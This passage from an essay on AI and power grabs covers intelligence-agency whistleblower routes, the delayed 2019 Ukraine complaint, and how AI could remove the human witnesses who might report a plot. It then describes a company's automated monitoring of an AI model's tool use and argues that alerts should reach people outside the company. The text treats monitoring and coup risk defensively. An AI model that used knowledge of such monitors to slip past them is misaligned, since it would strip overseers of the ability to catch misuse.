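Intelligence staff, such as those who test models at the NSA, have a narrower route. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice, and the committees received it about three weeks late, after a public row. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following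 year. A complaint that a president was misusing a secret AI system would go through the same officials.

These whistleblower protections only work if there are people who know enough to report wrongdoing. Forethought warns that AI could do military research without any human workers "who might whistleblow". If each person who knew of a plot independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 99% with a hundred people, but only 14% with three.

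Automated monitoring could replace some of these witnesses. OpenAI already monitors all work in which Astra models use tools, and its system alerts people who can stop the work. But those people work for OpenAI, and the system looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by the executive giving it orders. To protect against a coup, some of the alerts would have to go to people outside the company whom the chief executive can't dismiss.
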